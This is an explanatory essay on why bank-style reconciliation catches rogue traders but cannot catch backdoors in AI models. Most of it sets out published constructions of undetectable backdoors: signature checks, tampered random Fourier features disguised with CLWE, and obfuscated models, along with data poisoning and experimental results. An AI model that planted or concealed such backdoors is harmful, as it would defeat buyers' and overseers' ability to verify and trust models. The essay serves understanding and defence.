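# Undetectable backdoors in AI models and the limits of bank-style reconciliation

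## How a bank finds a hidden position

A backdoor in an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model answers normally. For example, a coding assistant might write sound software for every customer except the one whose name the saboteur chose as the trigger. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors evade every efficient test, so a company that buys a model, or builds one with many contributors, cannot establish that it has no backdoor just by testing it.

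Banks have faced a similar problem for much longer. A trader can commit a bank to an enormous bet in seconds, and a dishonest one can enter false records to hide it. Banks limit the size of positions, keep traders away from the books and make them take holidays, but the control that bears most directly on a hidden trade is reconciliation, in which someone compares two independently kept records of the same thing and explains every difference. Such a difference is called a break. When the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, fined the Swiss bank UBS, its *Final Notice* (2012) used "break" to mean an item that fails to match between two systems or two counterparties.

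Whether something like reconciliation could work for an AI model depends on why it works for a bank, which is easiest to see by following a single trade.

### One trade and its records

A stock-index future is a contract whose value follows a share index. The buyer gains when the index rises and loses when it falls. A clearing house stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees payment. It requires a deposit from each side, called the initial margin, and every day it collects cash from those who lost and pays it to those who gained. This daily payment is called the variation margin, and the demand for it is a margin call.

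The bank first learns of the trade at capture, when the trader or an assistant enters it into the front-office system. The entry records the contract, whether it was bought or sold, the quantity, the price and the counterparty. The bank calculates the desk's risk and running profit from these entries. At this stage, everything it knows about the trade comes from the person who made it.

To confirm a trade, the back office, the staff who process trades but do not make them, checks the details against the other party's version. The exchange and the clearing house can supply that version the same day for a future, but two banks with a private contract may not exchange documents until weeks later. *Not Just One Man*, a case study of the Barings collapse, compares a trader who runs his own back office to a shop assistant who works the till and also banks the takings, with nobody to check one amount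 against the other.

When a trade settles, money or securities change hands. With a future, some money changes hands every day. Each payment appears in the recipient's accounts, which the trader cannot edit.

The back office then compares the bank's position in each contract with the clearing house's statement, the cash it expected to pay with the cash that left, and the margin it calculated with the margin the clearing house demanded. It also compares the bank's own systems with one another, since the front office and the accountants often use separate programs. Most discrepancies, known as breaks, have innocent causes, such as a mistyped price or a trade entered after the evening cut-off. Once a clerk finds the cause and someone corrects the record, the break disappears.

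### A fictitious hedge

In this invented example, the trader wants to hide a position. The index stands at 5,000 and each contract is worth €10 a point, so one contract is worth €50,000. On Monday the trader buys 1,000 contracts, which gives a desk with a €5 million limit an exposure of €50 million. The clearing house requires a deposit of €4,000 a contract, or €4 million. On Tuesday the index falls 100 points to 4,900, and the position loses 1,000 × 100 × €10 = €1 million.

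To stay under the limit, the trader records a fake sale that seems to cancel the purchase. The desk's recorded net exposure is now zero, and on Tuesday the fake sale shows a €1 million profit that offsets the real loss. The trader could invent a sale of 1,000 futures on the same exchange, or a forward (a private contract with another bank) that starts in 60 days. In this example, banks confirm such forwards five days before they start.

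| When | What the bank compares | Invented futures sale | Invented forward sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday night | Desk's futures position with the clearing house's | Break: 0 against 1,000 contracts | Agreement: 1,000 on both sides |
| Tuesday morning | Deposit the desk's futures imply with the deposit demanded | Break: nothing against €4 million | Agreement: €4 million on both sides |
| Tuesday night | Expected with actual cash for the day | Break: nothing against €1 million | Break of €1 million only if the other bank owes collateral under the forward |
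| Day 55 | Forward with the other bank's confirmation | Does not apply | Break: the other bank has no such contract |
| Day 60 | Expected with actual settlement | Does not apply | Break: nothing arrives |

The bank discovers the invented futures sale within hours if it compares the right record with the clearing house's. But if the false sale appears only in the front-office system, the back office and the clearing house both show 1,000 contracts, so their records match. The mismatch is then between the front office and the back office, where it looks like a computer problem.

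The forward hides the position better, especially if the trader names a counterparty that owes no collateral, cancels the trade on day 54 and enters a new one for another 60 days, so that no confirmation ever falls due. Suppose the index has fallen to 4,600 by day 54. The bank has paid the clearing house €4 million, and its books show a matching €4 million gain on a forward for which nobody has paid anything. Cancelling the entry does not bring the cash back, and the clearing house still lists 1,000 contracts. The bank could phone the named counterparty at any time. It could also count how often the desk cancels trades just before their confirmation date, or ask why a desk that appears to have no exposure needs so much money.

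### Why the comparison works

These comparisons work only if the position is real, because a real futures position obliges the bank to pay someone who keeps separate books and wants the money. The trader can enter false records in the bank's system but cannot change the clearing house's. A commitment that left no trace outside the trader's reach until it went wrong would pass every comparison in the table.

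The two records also have to measure the same quantity. A clerk can compare the number of contracts in one record with the number in the other, but can't compare one trader's position with a margin payment that covers forty desks until somebody splits the payment up. The total may contain the information the clerk needs, but the clerk can't extract it from the total alone.

The clerk also has to know what the difference should be, which in the example is zero. There are exceptions, such as a trade that one side recorded before midnight and the other after, but they have known causes and disappear within days. This standard is strict, because even one extra contract counts as a break, but it weakens once the staff come to expect a few dozen differences from a particular desk. A hidden position can then go unnoticed among them.

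Where these conditions hold, the clerk doesn't have to guess whether the trader invented a forward, a future or something else, because any false entry that changes the total produces a difference somewhere. The clerk does need an explanation of that difference from an outside source. If the clerk simply records the trader's explanation, the bank no longer has an independent second record and is relying, as it was at capture, on the word of the person who made the trade.

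### Barings, Société Générale and UBS

In each of the three cases below, the damaging position was in exchange-traded contracts, and an exchange or clearer had a record of it throughout.

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed on 26 February 1995. Nick Leeson, who ran its futures subsidiary in Singapore, was supposed to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges by buying on one and selling on the other. Instead, he made outright bets and put them in account 88888. Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, put the loss at £827 million when he presented the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) to Parliament that July (Hansard, 1995). The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) gives the group's recorded capital as about £350 million.

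Leeson ran both the trading and the back office, and he had a systems consultant remove account 88888 from the daily reports to London. *Not Just One Man* notes that the account still appeared in the margin file Singapore sent to London. It also reports that on 24 February London believed it had sold 30,112 Nikkei index contracts in Singapore, when it had in fact bought 21,928 more than it had sold. According to *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, Maitland Chambers' summary of a later High Court judgment on the subsidiary's auditors, in most months from February 1993 Leeson had false entries made that brought the account's balance to nil at the month end, and reversed them the next day. The judge excused the auditors for not testing a zero-balance account for open positions, but found them negligent over a discrepancy that the zeroed balance did not hide. The 1993 balance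 sheet showed the exchange owing the subsidiary more margin than the subsidiary held for its customers. The exchange should have owed less than the subsidiary held, and the excess was margin on positions that belonged to no customer.

Managers in London sent Singapore money without trying to reconcile the requests to any known trading position, according to Clarke's summary in Hansard. They seem to have thought they were lending to clients, and did not ask why they were lending more than £300 million against about £31 million of client collateral. Throughout 1994, no one accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities. The Independent's *Barings was warned twice about disaster two warnings of disaster* reported that on 5 January 1995 the exchange contacted the subsidiary about a $100 million discrepancy in the margin payments on account 88888. *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson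 trades, says Singapore report*, a press report on the Singapore government's inquiry, says the inquiry found that details of the margin calls on all the Singapore trades went to the group's securities arm every day. One executive, Tony Hawes, did grow worried about the unreconciled position, according to a document that The Independent quoted, and arranged a visit for 6 February, less than three weeks before the bank collapsed.

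Thirteen years later the French bank Société Générale found that Jérôme Kerviel, a trader in its equity derivatives division, had bought €49 billion of index futures in just over two weeks of January 2008. Closing the position cost €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the profits he had made and hidden in 2007. *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's internal inspection report, counts 947 fictitious trades that he used to hide such positions. He cancelled them before they led to a confirmation or a settlement. Some had start dates far in the future, so nobody would confirm them until a few days before those dates. Others named a subsidiary whose books the bank compared with its own only once a month. Many had a placeholder such as "pending" instead of the counterparty's name, and these counted towards the front office's risk figures but never reached the accounts.

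The real futures went through the books in the ordinary way. The back office compared the amounts the clearing firm claimed with those the bank's own accounting system calculated, and a real position passes that check because both sides have recorded it. The inspectors list only one alert from this check. But nobody had the job of checking how large the payments were. One account at the clearing firm in Frankfurt held only the trades of Kerviel's main portfolio group. In early November 2007 it generated up to 60% of the net deposits the division owed that firm, and the staff who covered the deposits did not know whose account it was. The margin calls went out as one daily sum for the whole bank, so his share could not be seen separately.

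Société Générale also counted 39 occasions on which a control had flagged an anomaly directly linked to the fraud. In June 2007 the comparison with the subsidiary showed two differences, of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion. Staff nearly always followed their procedures, which required them to get differences resolved but not to check whether the explanations were true. Kerviel would give an explanation, seven times supported by a forged email, and cancel or amend the trade. In July an assistant in the middle office, which supports traders and is meant to be independent of them, answered a query by passing on Kerviel's explanation unchanged.

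Kerviel's concealment ended after a calculation of regulatory capital turned up eight very large forwards. After he had given unintelligible answers for several days, a manager suggested calling the supposed counterparty, and the call showed that the trade was fictitious. Inspectors later compared the front office's net position in each futures contract on 18 January with the depositary's, a check the bank had not been doing routinely, and found 24 fictitious trades. They tried the same check on shares but had to give up, because the bank's share inventory already differed too much from the depositaries' records. This shows how reconciliation can fail when a difference of zero is no longer the normal result.

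After the French case, UBS reviewed its own exposure to rogue trading in 2008. In a follow-up in December 2010, it decided not to review its business in exchange-traded funds (ETFs, funds whose shares trade like ordinary shares) separately, because a recent audit had covered that desk. In September 2011 the bank discovered that Kweku Adoboli, a trader on the same desk in London, had lost $2.3 billion, mainly on index futures. According to the FSA, he disguised his positions by entering real futures late in the risk system, booking imaginary futures to a counterparty named only as "internal", and inventing ETF trades, some with deferred settlement dates so that no one would expect cash or shares to arrive until later.

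At UBS, the reconciliations produced breaks, and people discussed them at length. One of the one-sided internal futures was on the daily list of exceptions from mid-July 2011 until Adoboli reversed it in August. The July month-end check of the balance sheet found a break of 209 million Swiss francs. The break was still open when the check closed on 11 August, and senior staff learned of it on 19 August. A risk committee then concluded that no money was at risk. Adoboli cleared the break himself on 31 August, and the next day the operations staff recorded the positions as flat, two weeks before UBS learned the truth.

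The reasons the FSA gives are mostly about habit. The operations division saw its job as helping traders clear breaks, and its junior staff expected this desk to have many. When Adoboli said he had been too busy to book some ETF trades and had used internal futures as stand-ins, his managers told him in writing that the practice was unacceptable but did not check whether his story was true. Reports of cancelled and late ETF trades were going to a former supervisor of the desk.

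### Weights, training, backdoors and triggers

As soon as a trader opens a futures position, it also appears in someone else's books. A behaviour in an AI model has no such second entry because of how developers make models.

The model behind a modern chatbot is a very long calculation. It turns the input into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what the calculation produces. A large language model has hundreds of billions of them, and some have more than a trillion. The developer starts with random weights and runs the model on an example. A program measures how far the output is from the desired one, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training repeats this over an enormous body of text. Later rounds use smaller, more carefully chosen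 sets of examples to train the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

The same process will fit a backdoor if the examples contain one. Someone can poison the data by slipping in examples that pair a trigger with an unwanted behaviour, and the training program cannot distinguish the examples the developer would have rejected from the rest. The trigger can be a rare phrase, a date, a small mark in the corner of an image, or some property of the input that no reader would notice.

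Many people can affect a model. Staff collect and filter the data, contractors write and grade examples, and a developer may collect web pages that anyone could have published. Engineers write the training code using software libraries that outsiders maintain. Whoever launches the run can choose the random seed, the number from which the program derives its supposedly random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Anyone with write access to the files that store the finished weights can alter or replace them. A company that gets a model from a supplier depends on all these people, most of whom it will never meet.

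A model's weights are complete and available to anyone who holds the file, but they cannot serve as a ledger because a single weight has no particular meaning by itself. A ledger line such as "Bought 1,000 contracts" records a fact about the bank whatever the next line says, whereas a weight of 0.0137 contributes to a great many answers, each of which also depends on billions of other weights. Researchers can trace parts of what some models compute, but they have no procedure that takes in the weights and returns a list of everything the model will do.

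The general way to learn what a model does with an input is to run it on that input, but there are far too many inputs to test them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10<sup>94</sup> messages that are just 20 fragments long. A model with a backdoor can give the same answers as a model without one until a message contains the trigger, and no equivalent of a margin call exposes the backdoor before then.

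Two honestly trained models should not be expected to match exactly. If a developer trained the same model twice, with the same data and code but a different random seed, the two files would differ in almost every weight. Comparing them line by line would produce billions of breaks, even though no one had done anything wrong.

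## Backdoors that testing cannot find

A buyer can check a model for a backdoor by running it on many inputs, but how much this helps depends on how rare the trigger is. If a fraction *p* of inputs contain the trigger, *N* independent random tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, or approximately *e*<sup>−*pN*</sup>. For a trigger that occurs in one input per million, 3 million tests all miss with probability *e*<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5%. The buyer therefore has about a 95% chance of finding the backdoor, provided someone recognises the planted behaviour when it appears.

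Suppose the trigger has to match a secret string of 128 zeros and ones, which takes up as much space as sixteen typed letters. A random input matches it with probability 2<sup>−128</sup>, or about 3 in 10<sup>39</sup>. A trillion (10<sup>12</sup>) tests find it with probability about 3 in 10<sup>27</sup>. At a trillion tests a second, the buyer would need more than seven billion billion years for an even chance of finding it.

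This arithmetic covers only testers who choose inputs at random. A real tester can use earlier answers to choose the next input, and a saboteur can't know in advance what every tester will try. Showing that a backdoor is safe from all testers requires first defining what counts as a successful test.

### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) defined undetectable backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their running example is a bank that pays an outside firm, which they call Snoogle, to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The model takes the customer's name, age, income and address and the amount requested. The bank uses held-back data to check that the model is as accurate as Snoogle promised. But a dishonest Snoogle could build the model so that altering a few bits of any application, such as the last digits of the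 amount, guarantees approval. It could then sell the alteration to applicants as a "profile-cleaning" service.

The definition uses three programs. **Train**, the honest procedure, takes labelled examples and returns a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". The other two make up the backdoor. **Backdoor** also trains a classifier, but returns a backdoor key with it. **Activate** takes an ordinary input and the key, and returns a slightly altered input on which the backdoored classifier gives the opposite answer. The change must stay within a fixed limit, for instance on the number of bits altered. Snoogle promises the bank that it will run Train, runs Backdoor instead, and uses Activate to alter each paying customer's application.

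The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell what Backdoor returns from what Train returns. One can picture this as a game. A referee secretly runs one of the two procedures and gives the tester access to the result. The tester knows how both procedures work but does not have the key, and has to answer "backdoored" or "clean". The distinguishing advantage is the gap between how often the tester answers "backdoored" when that is true and how often when it is false:

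advantage = | Pr["backdoored" given a model from Backdoor] − Pr["backdoored" given a model from Train] |

A test that flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.8. A test that flags half of each has an advantage of 0, which is no better than tossing a coin. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. Both "efficient" and "negligible" are defined using a number *n*, the security parameter, which in practice sets the length of the keys. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, and an advantage is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of *n*. A saboteur who chooses longer keys needs modestly more computing time, but the tester's advantage shrinks much faster than that time grows.

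The definition compares the range of models that Train might produce with the range that Backdoor might produce. It does not compare the delivered model with a single correct file, because two honest training runs give different weights. Anything an efficient tester can measure, including accuracy, must be the same for both ranges, so triggered inputs must almost never appear in ordinary data.

How hard this is to achieve depends on what the tester can see. In black-box undetectability, the tester can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. In white-box undetectability, the tester has the model's complete description, including every weight. The white-box requirement is stricter because anyone who has the whole model can also run any check that relies on queries, as Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random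 Fourier Features*. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version, in which the tester sees only summary statistics such as the average error. A bank that accepts a model based on its overall accuracy is this kind of tester.

Non-replicability concerns who can use the backdoor, and a backdoor can be non-replicable without being hidden. The definition compares two people who are each trying to produce a new triggered input. One has only the model, while the other can also use Activate to get triggered versions of as many inputs as they like. To succeed, a person must produce two inputs that are close together but get different answers, and the triggered input can't be one of Activate's own outputs. The backdoor is non-replicable if access to Activate improves the chance of success at most negligibly. The definition has to be a comparison because many ordinary models have such pairs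 anyway, and a determined person may find one without any help.

### A backdoor with a checksum

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a simpler construction before their main one. The saboteur adds a small circuit alongside a finished model. The circuit divides the numbers in the input into *n* groups and checks whether each group contains an odd or even number of positive entries. It compares the resulting pattern with a secret pattern that the saboteur chose at random. If every group matches, the circuit replaces the model's answer with one that the saboteur has marked elsewhere in the input. Otherwise, it leaves the model's answer unchanged.

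With four groups, for example, the secret might be odd, even, odd, odd. An input whose groups are odd, odd, odd, even differs from the secret in the second and fourth places, and the saboteur can correct it by changing the sign of one number in each of those groups. Any input needs at most *n* such changes, plus one to mark the desired answer. A random pattern of four matches one time in sixteen, which is far too often, but with 128 groups the probability falls to 2<sup>−128</sup>.

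Choosing queries cleverly doesn't help against this circuit. Until a query happens to match the secret pattern, the circuit answers exactly as the clean model would, so the tester learns only that a few of the 2<sup>128</sup> possible patterns are wrong. A tester who makes *q* queries therefore succeeds with probability at most *q* × 2<sup>−128</sup>, the same bound as for random sampling.

The construction fails if anyone reads the code, because the secret pattern stored in the circuit reveals that the backdoor exists and how to use it. Someone who hasn't seen the code can also work out what triggered inputs have in common by collecting enough of them. This would be a commercial problem for Snoogle, since a few customers could pool their cleaned applications and set up a rival service.

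### Replacing the checksum with a signature

To close this gap, the saboteur needs a check that the model can carry out without containing the secret needed to pass it. Digital signatures provide such a check. A signer generates a pair of keys, keeps the signing key private and publishes the verification key. The signer can use the signing key to sign any message. Anyone with the verification key can confirm that a signature belongs to a message, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature from that key alone. For example, a phone can use the manufacturer's verification key to check that an update came from the manufacturer. The phone doesn't contain the signing key, so a thief who takes it apart still can't sign a false update.

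In the signature version of the backdoor, the model contains a verification key and Snoogle keeps the signing key, which serves as the backdoor key. The model treats every application as having three parts: the applicant's details, one bit that can stand for "approve" or "refuse", and some insignificant digits that may contain a signature. It checks whether those digits form a valid signature of the other two parts. If they do, the model gives the answer that the bit specifies; otherwise it answers as the original model would have. The digits in an honest application have a negligible chance of forming a valid signature.

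Snoogle cleans a profile by signing the applicant's details together with the bit for "approve" and writing the signature into the profile's insignificant digits. The signature is valid only for those details, so the applicant cannot pass it on to a neighbour.

It follows that no efficient tester can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who found one would have produced a valid signature without the signing key. With only someone's verification key, a forger could then build a backdoored model around it, which requires no secret, and run the tester's method on that model. Any differing input the method found would contain a forged signature. The forger would succeed exactly as often as the tester, which is a negligible fraction of the time if the signature scheme is secure.

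The argument holds even if the tester can go beyond queries and read the entire backdoored model alongside the original. The tester still cannot find an input on which the two models give different answers. A bank that somehow held the clean original could reconcile the two models answer by answer for years without finding a break.

Non-replicability has a similar basis. Cryptographers require a strong signature scheme to resist forgery even by someone who has obtained signatures on many messages they chose. A customer who has bought a hundred cleaned applications is in the same position, so they cannot use those examples to clean another application themselves.

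| What an outsider has | Checksum backdoor | Signature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Cannot find it | Cannot find it |
| Many triggered inputs | Can make new ones | Cannot make new ones |
| The full description of the model | Can see the check and trigger it | May see the check but cannot trigger it |

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a version for image classifiers. In their scenario, the buyer tests the finished model on images that the trainer has never seen and accepts it if it is accurate enough. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, the clean model was right 92.26% of the time. The backdoored model scored 92.29% on images without a valid signature and 0.80% on images with one. The second score is below the roughly 10% expected from guessing because the planted circuit is designed to pick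 a wrong answer. On ImageNet, which has larger images, both models scored 80.11% without a valid signature, and the backdoored model scored 1.03% with one.

The experiment also revealed two practical difficulties that the loan example leaves out. First, the input must have room for the signature. The shorter of the two kinds that Ngo and colleagues used is 512 bits long, and the longer one, at 2,420 bytes, did not fit into a CIFAR-10 picture. The last digits of a loan amount could not hold either, so Snoogle would need a larger input, such as a scanned payslip. Second, checking for the signature takes time. In the worst case, with a small network and the longer signature, it took 25.8 times as long as the network's own calculation. The black-box definition covers the model's answers but not how long they take, and a buyer who knew how fast a clean model should run might well have become suspicious.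 The relative delay was smaller for larger networks, and Ngo and colleagues expect that better engineering would reduce it.

### What the theorem needs and what it covers

Formally, if one-way functions exist, then every training procedure has a backdoor that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. A computer can evaluate a one-way function quickly but cannot feasibly recover an input from its output. Cryptographers can build a secure signature scheme from any such function.

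Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. The cryptographers Liu and Pass call this the most important open problem in their field. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted a well-known conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems, but it does not settle the question, because an algorithm can run faster than exponential time and still be much too slow to forge a signature. The missing proof should give a buyer little reassurance. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains that all of cryptography relies on one-way functions, so the backdoor is undetectable by queries as long as any kind of cryptography is possible. If testers had an efficient way to find these backdoors whatever signature scheme the saboteur used, they could also forge the signatures that protect software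 updates.

The theorem applies to any classifier, whether its inputs are text, images or numbers, because the construction adds a check beside the original model without changing it. A saboteur could therefore add the check with an afternoon's access to the finished file, without the training data or any control over the training run. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, with certain signature schemes, the verification fits into four layers, so adding it to a network that already has four or more doesn't make the network deeper.

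The guarantee has a serious limit because someone who opens the model may see the signature check. In the simplest version, the check is a separate piece of code, and an engineer who found it inside a loan model would have every reason to send the model back, even without being able to trigger the backdoor or learn which customers had used it. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the check in this construction, but for a narrower class of models they also devised backdoors that remain undetectable to someone who reads every weight.

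### How a planted backdoor differs from an adversarial example

Ordinary classifiers already have a weakness that looks much like a backdoor from outside. Researchers have known for years that a tiny, carefully chosen change to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, even if nobody has planted anything. The altered image is called an adversarial example. A sceptic might therefore ask what Snoogle's customers are paying for, if they could fool a model without a backdoor in the same way.

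They are paying partly for the signing key. Anyone with enough skill and access to a model can search for its natural adversarial examples, including the bank's own security staff before the bank uses the model, but that search cannot produce a signed application without the key. A planted backdoor can also work with a much smaller change to the input. For an input of *d* numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues put a natural adversarial change at roughly √*d* and a planted one at *d*<sup>ε</sup>, where ε can be a small fraction. With a million numbers and ε = ¼, the natural change is 1,000 and the planted one is about 32.

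More importantly, better training can reduce natural adversarial examples but not planted ones. Suppose a training procedure produced models with no adversarial examples at all. The theorem covers every training procedure, including this one, so Snoogle could deliver a model in which every input has a nearby version that triggers the backdoor, and no efficient tester limited to queries could tell it from a perfectly robust model. A laboratory that certified models as robust by querying them would have to pass Snoogle's model along with honestly trained ones, or fail them all.

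### What a buyer learns from an acceptance test

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, replaced guidance from 2011 and covers how US banks should check models they did not build. It recommends outcomes analysis, which means comparing a model's outputs with real-world results, and advises banks to understand how a supplier's model was designed and what data went into it. It also acknowledges that a supplier may withhold the code, data or methodology as proprietary. A bank in that situation has to rely more on outcomes analysis, so it is close to having only black-box access.

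This guidance does not cover generative AI, including chatbots. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two regulators, the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use it. A conventional loan classifier like Snoogle's is within scope, however, and would pass.

It would pass because the accuracy the bank measures is real. Suppose the bank runs the model on 100,000 past applications and it decides 95% of them correctly. Snoogle has not rigged the result, and the bank can expect about the same accuracy on future applications of the same kind. The test can also rule out common faults. If none of the 100,000 applications triggers a particular fault, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 similar applications would. This is a sensible way to look for honest mistakes, since a mistake that affects many customers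 will also affect many test cases.

The inference fails when someone uses the key to choose inputs. The test cases came from customers who had never heard of the profile-cleaning service. A customer who has paid for it submits a kind of application that was almost certainly not in the sample. Adding more past applications makes the accuracy estimate more precise but gives the bank no information about applications from the service's customers. Setting a higher pass mark wouldn't help either, because the backdoored model gets the same score that the honest one would have.

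Or Zamir, one of the four researchers behind the theorem, called it "inherently dangerous" to let somebody else train a network and then use it as received (Institute for Advanced Study, *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning*, 2022). The bank could try to disable a backdoor it cannot find by training the model further before using it, or by adding random noise to each application. Otherwise it has to wait for the loans to go bad. Suppose it makes 50,000 loans in a year, including 200 to Snoogle's customers, who never repay. If 3% of loans normally default, the rate rises to about 3.4%, which the bank could easily attribute to a weak economy.

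## Backdoors that reading the weights cannot find

To stay hidden under white-box access, a backdoor must leave every weight looking as it would after honest training, so it cannot rely on a visible extra part such as the signature check. Honestly trained weights look different in different kinds of model, so each proof published since 2022 applies only to certain models.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

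Goldwasser and colleagues started with models whose first layer stays random. Training normally adjusts every layer of a network. In the random Fourier features method, the developer fills the first layer with random numbers, leaves them alone and trains only the last layer. This is a cheap way to let a simple classifier draw curved boundaries between its categories. The finished classifier computes

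*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub> · cos(2π(⟨*g*<sub>i</sub>, *x*⟩ + *b*<sub>i</sub>)) )

The input *x* is a list of *d* numbers. Each *g*<sub>i</sub> is a list of *d* random numbers that an honest developer draws from the standard bell curve. To compute ⟨*g*<sub>i</sub>, *x*⟩, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It then adds a random number *b*<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1 and takes the cosine, which gives a value between −1 and 1. Training chooses the weights *w*<sub>i</sub> that combine these values into a score. In a loan model, a positive score could mean "approve" and a negative one "refuse".

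A cosine repeats after every full turn and reverses its sign after half a turn. If ⟨*g*<sub>i</sub>, *x*⟩ + *b*<sub>i</sub> is 0.1 turns, the cosine is 0.81. Adding 3 turns leaves it at 0.81, and adding 3.5 makes it −0.81. The attacker chooses a secret list of numbers, *k*, as the backdoor key and draws every *g*<sub>i</sub> so that ⟨*g*<sub>i</sub>, *k*⟩ is almost exactly a whole number plus a half. Adding *k* to any input then reverses all the cosines. A score of −0.6 becomes +0.6, and the model approves the loan. Most entries of *k* are zero, so the customer has to change only a small part of the application.

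The tampered numbers must still pass for ordinary random ones. Their disguise depends on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). A tester receives many pairs (*y*, *z*), where *y* is a list of *d* numbers from the bell curve. In one version of the problem, *z* is just a random number between 0 and 1. In the other,

*z* = γ⟨*y*, *s*⟩ + *e* (mod 1)

where *s* is a secret direction, γ is a large scaling factor and *e* is a small random error. "Mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point, so 7.32 becomes 0.32. The tester has to decide which version the pairs came from. Anyone who knows *s* can calculate γ⟨*y*, *s*⟩ and see that it predicts *z*. For everyone else, discarding the whole-number part destroys the trend that an average or a correlation would pick up, and there are far too many directions to try one by one. Bruna, Regev and colleagues introduced the problem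 in *Continuous LWE* (2021). They proved that an efficient solution would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers believe those problems are hard.

The attacker gets the numbers for the first layer by, in effect, keeping only the lists *y* whose *z* falls very close to ½. Along the secret direction, these lists lie in thin, evenly spaced sheets, which is why researchers call them "Gaussian pancakes". From other directions, they look like the round cloud that ordinary random numbers would form.

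The attacker does not have to change anything else. If an efficient tester could tell the backdoored classifiers from honest ones, it could also be used to tell pancakes from ordinary numbers, which is as hard as solving CLWE. Someone with a batch of numbers of unknown origin could put them in the first layer, complete the training in the normal way and run the tester on the result. The rest of the training can't reveal the secret, because anyone could carry it out without knowing the secret.

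The same reasoning applies to a tester who also has the training data and the random numbers. A bank could specify the data and the algorithm, obtain a mathematical proof that Snoogle used exactly those, and still receive a backdoored model if nobody checked where the random numbers came from.

Goldwasser and colleagues also outline a version for networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The attacker makes the random first-layer weights vary slightly too much along a secret direction that involves only a few of the inputs. Moving an input along that direction produces unusually large values in the hidden layer, which raise the output. To find the direction, a tester would have to solve sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of determining whether a cloud of random points is stretched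 along an unknown direction with few nonzero entries.

Both versions need the first layer's weights to stay as the developer randomly drew them. Most developers train that layer too, which could disturb the planted pattern, so Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept.

### What the key is worth

Collins and colleagues planted this backdoor in September 2026 with two standard Python libraries for numerical work, without specialist cryptographic software. Their backdoored model classified 68.8% of ordinary inputs correctly, against 68.4% for a clean one. Adding the real key changed 86.9% of its predictions, and more than 99% when they made the half-turns more exact. None of six statistical checks, three on the weights and three on the models' behaviour, separated the backdoored model from the clean one. The checks gave the same result when used to compare two clean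 models.

The models were very small, taking at most 128 numbers as input. Hardness results like the one for CLWE describe what happens as the problem grows, so they guarantee nothing at this size, as Collins and colleagues acknowledge. The six checks were also general-purpose, and nobody in the experiment tried to design a detector for this particular backdoor.

Another of their measurements raises doubts about whether the key is useful. A random fake key changed 48.9% of the predictions. If each attempt is independent, someone who tried ten fake keys on the same application would fail to change the answer only about once in a thousand times. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a more general objection, which it credits to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. An outsider who has never seen the key can efficiently produce stronger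 adversarial examples against this model than the key provides, so Snoogle's customers would not need to buy the key.

The key is also easy to steal. Every triggered input is an ordinary input plus *k*, so a customer can recover *k* by subtracting the original application from the cleaned one, then use it to clean anyone else's. Collins and colleagues add that a bank that kept its applications might notice the same unusual change in many of them, even if it could find nothing wrong with the model.

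The theorem about detection still holds, so reading the weights cannot establish that a model of this kind is clean. But a backdoor that gives its owner no advantage is a poor guide to how much harm an undetectable one could do. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether anyone could build a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

### Hiding the check in an obfuscated model

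The signature backdoor is already non-replicable, and an attacker could hide its signature check by obfuscating the whole model. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it gives the same outputs at a similar speed, but nobody can work out how. This doesn't help the attacker if honest models are readable, because an obfuscated one would stand out.

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues therefore assume that honest developers obfuscate their models too (*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, 2024). They argue that companies might want to because a model's weights can reveal trade secrets and parts of its training data. In their setting, an honest developer trains a network by any method, obfuscates it and releases only the obfuscated version. They prove that every such procedure has a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable,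 if one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist.

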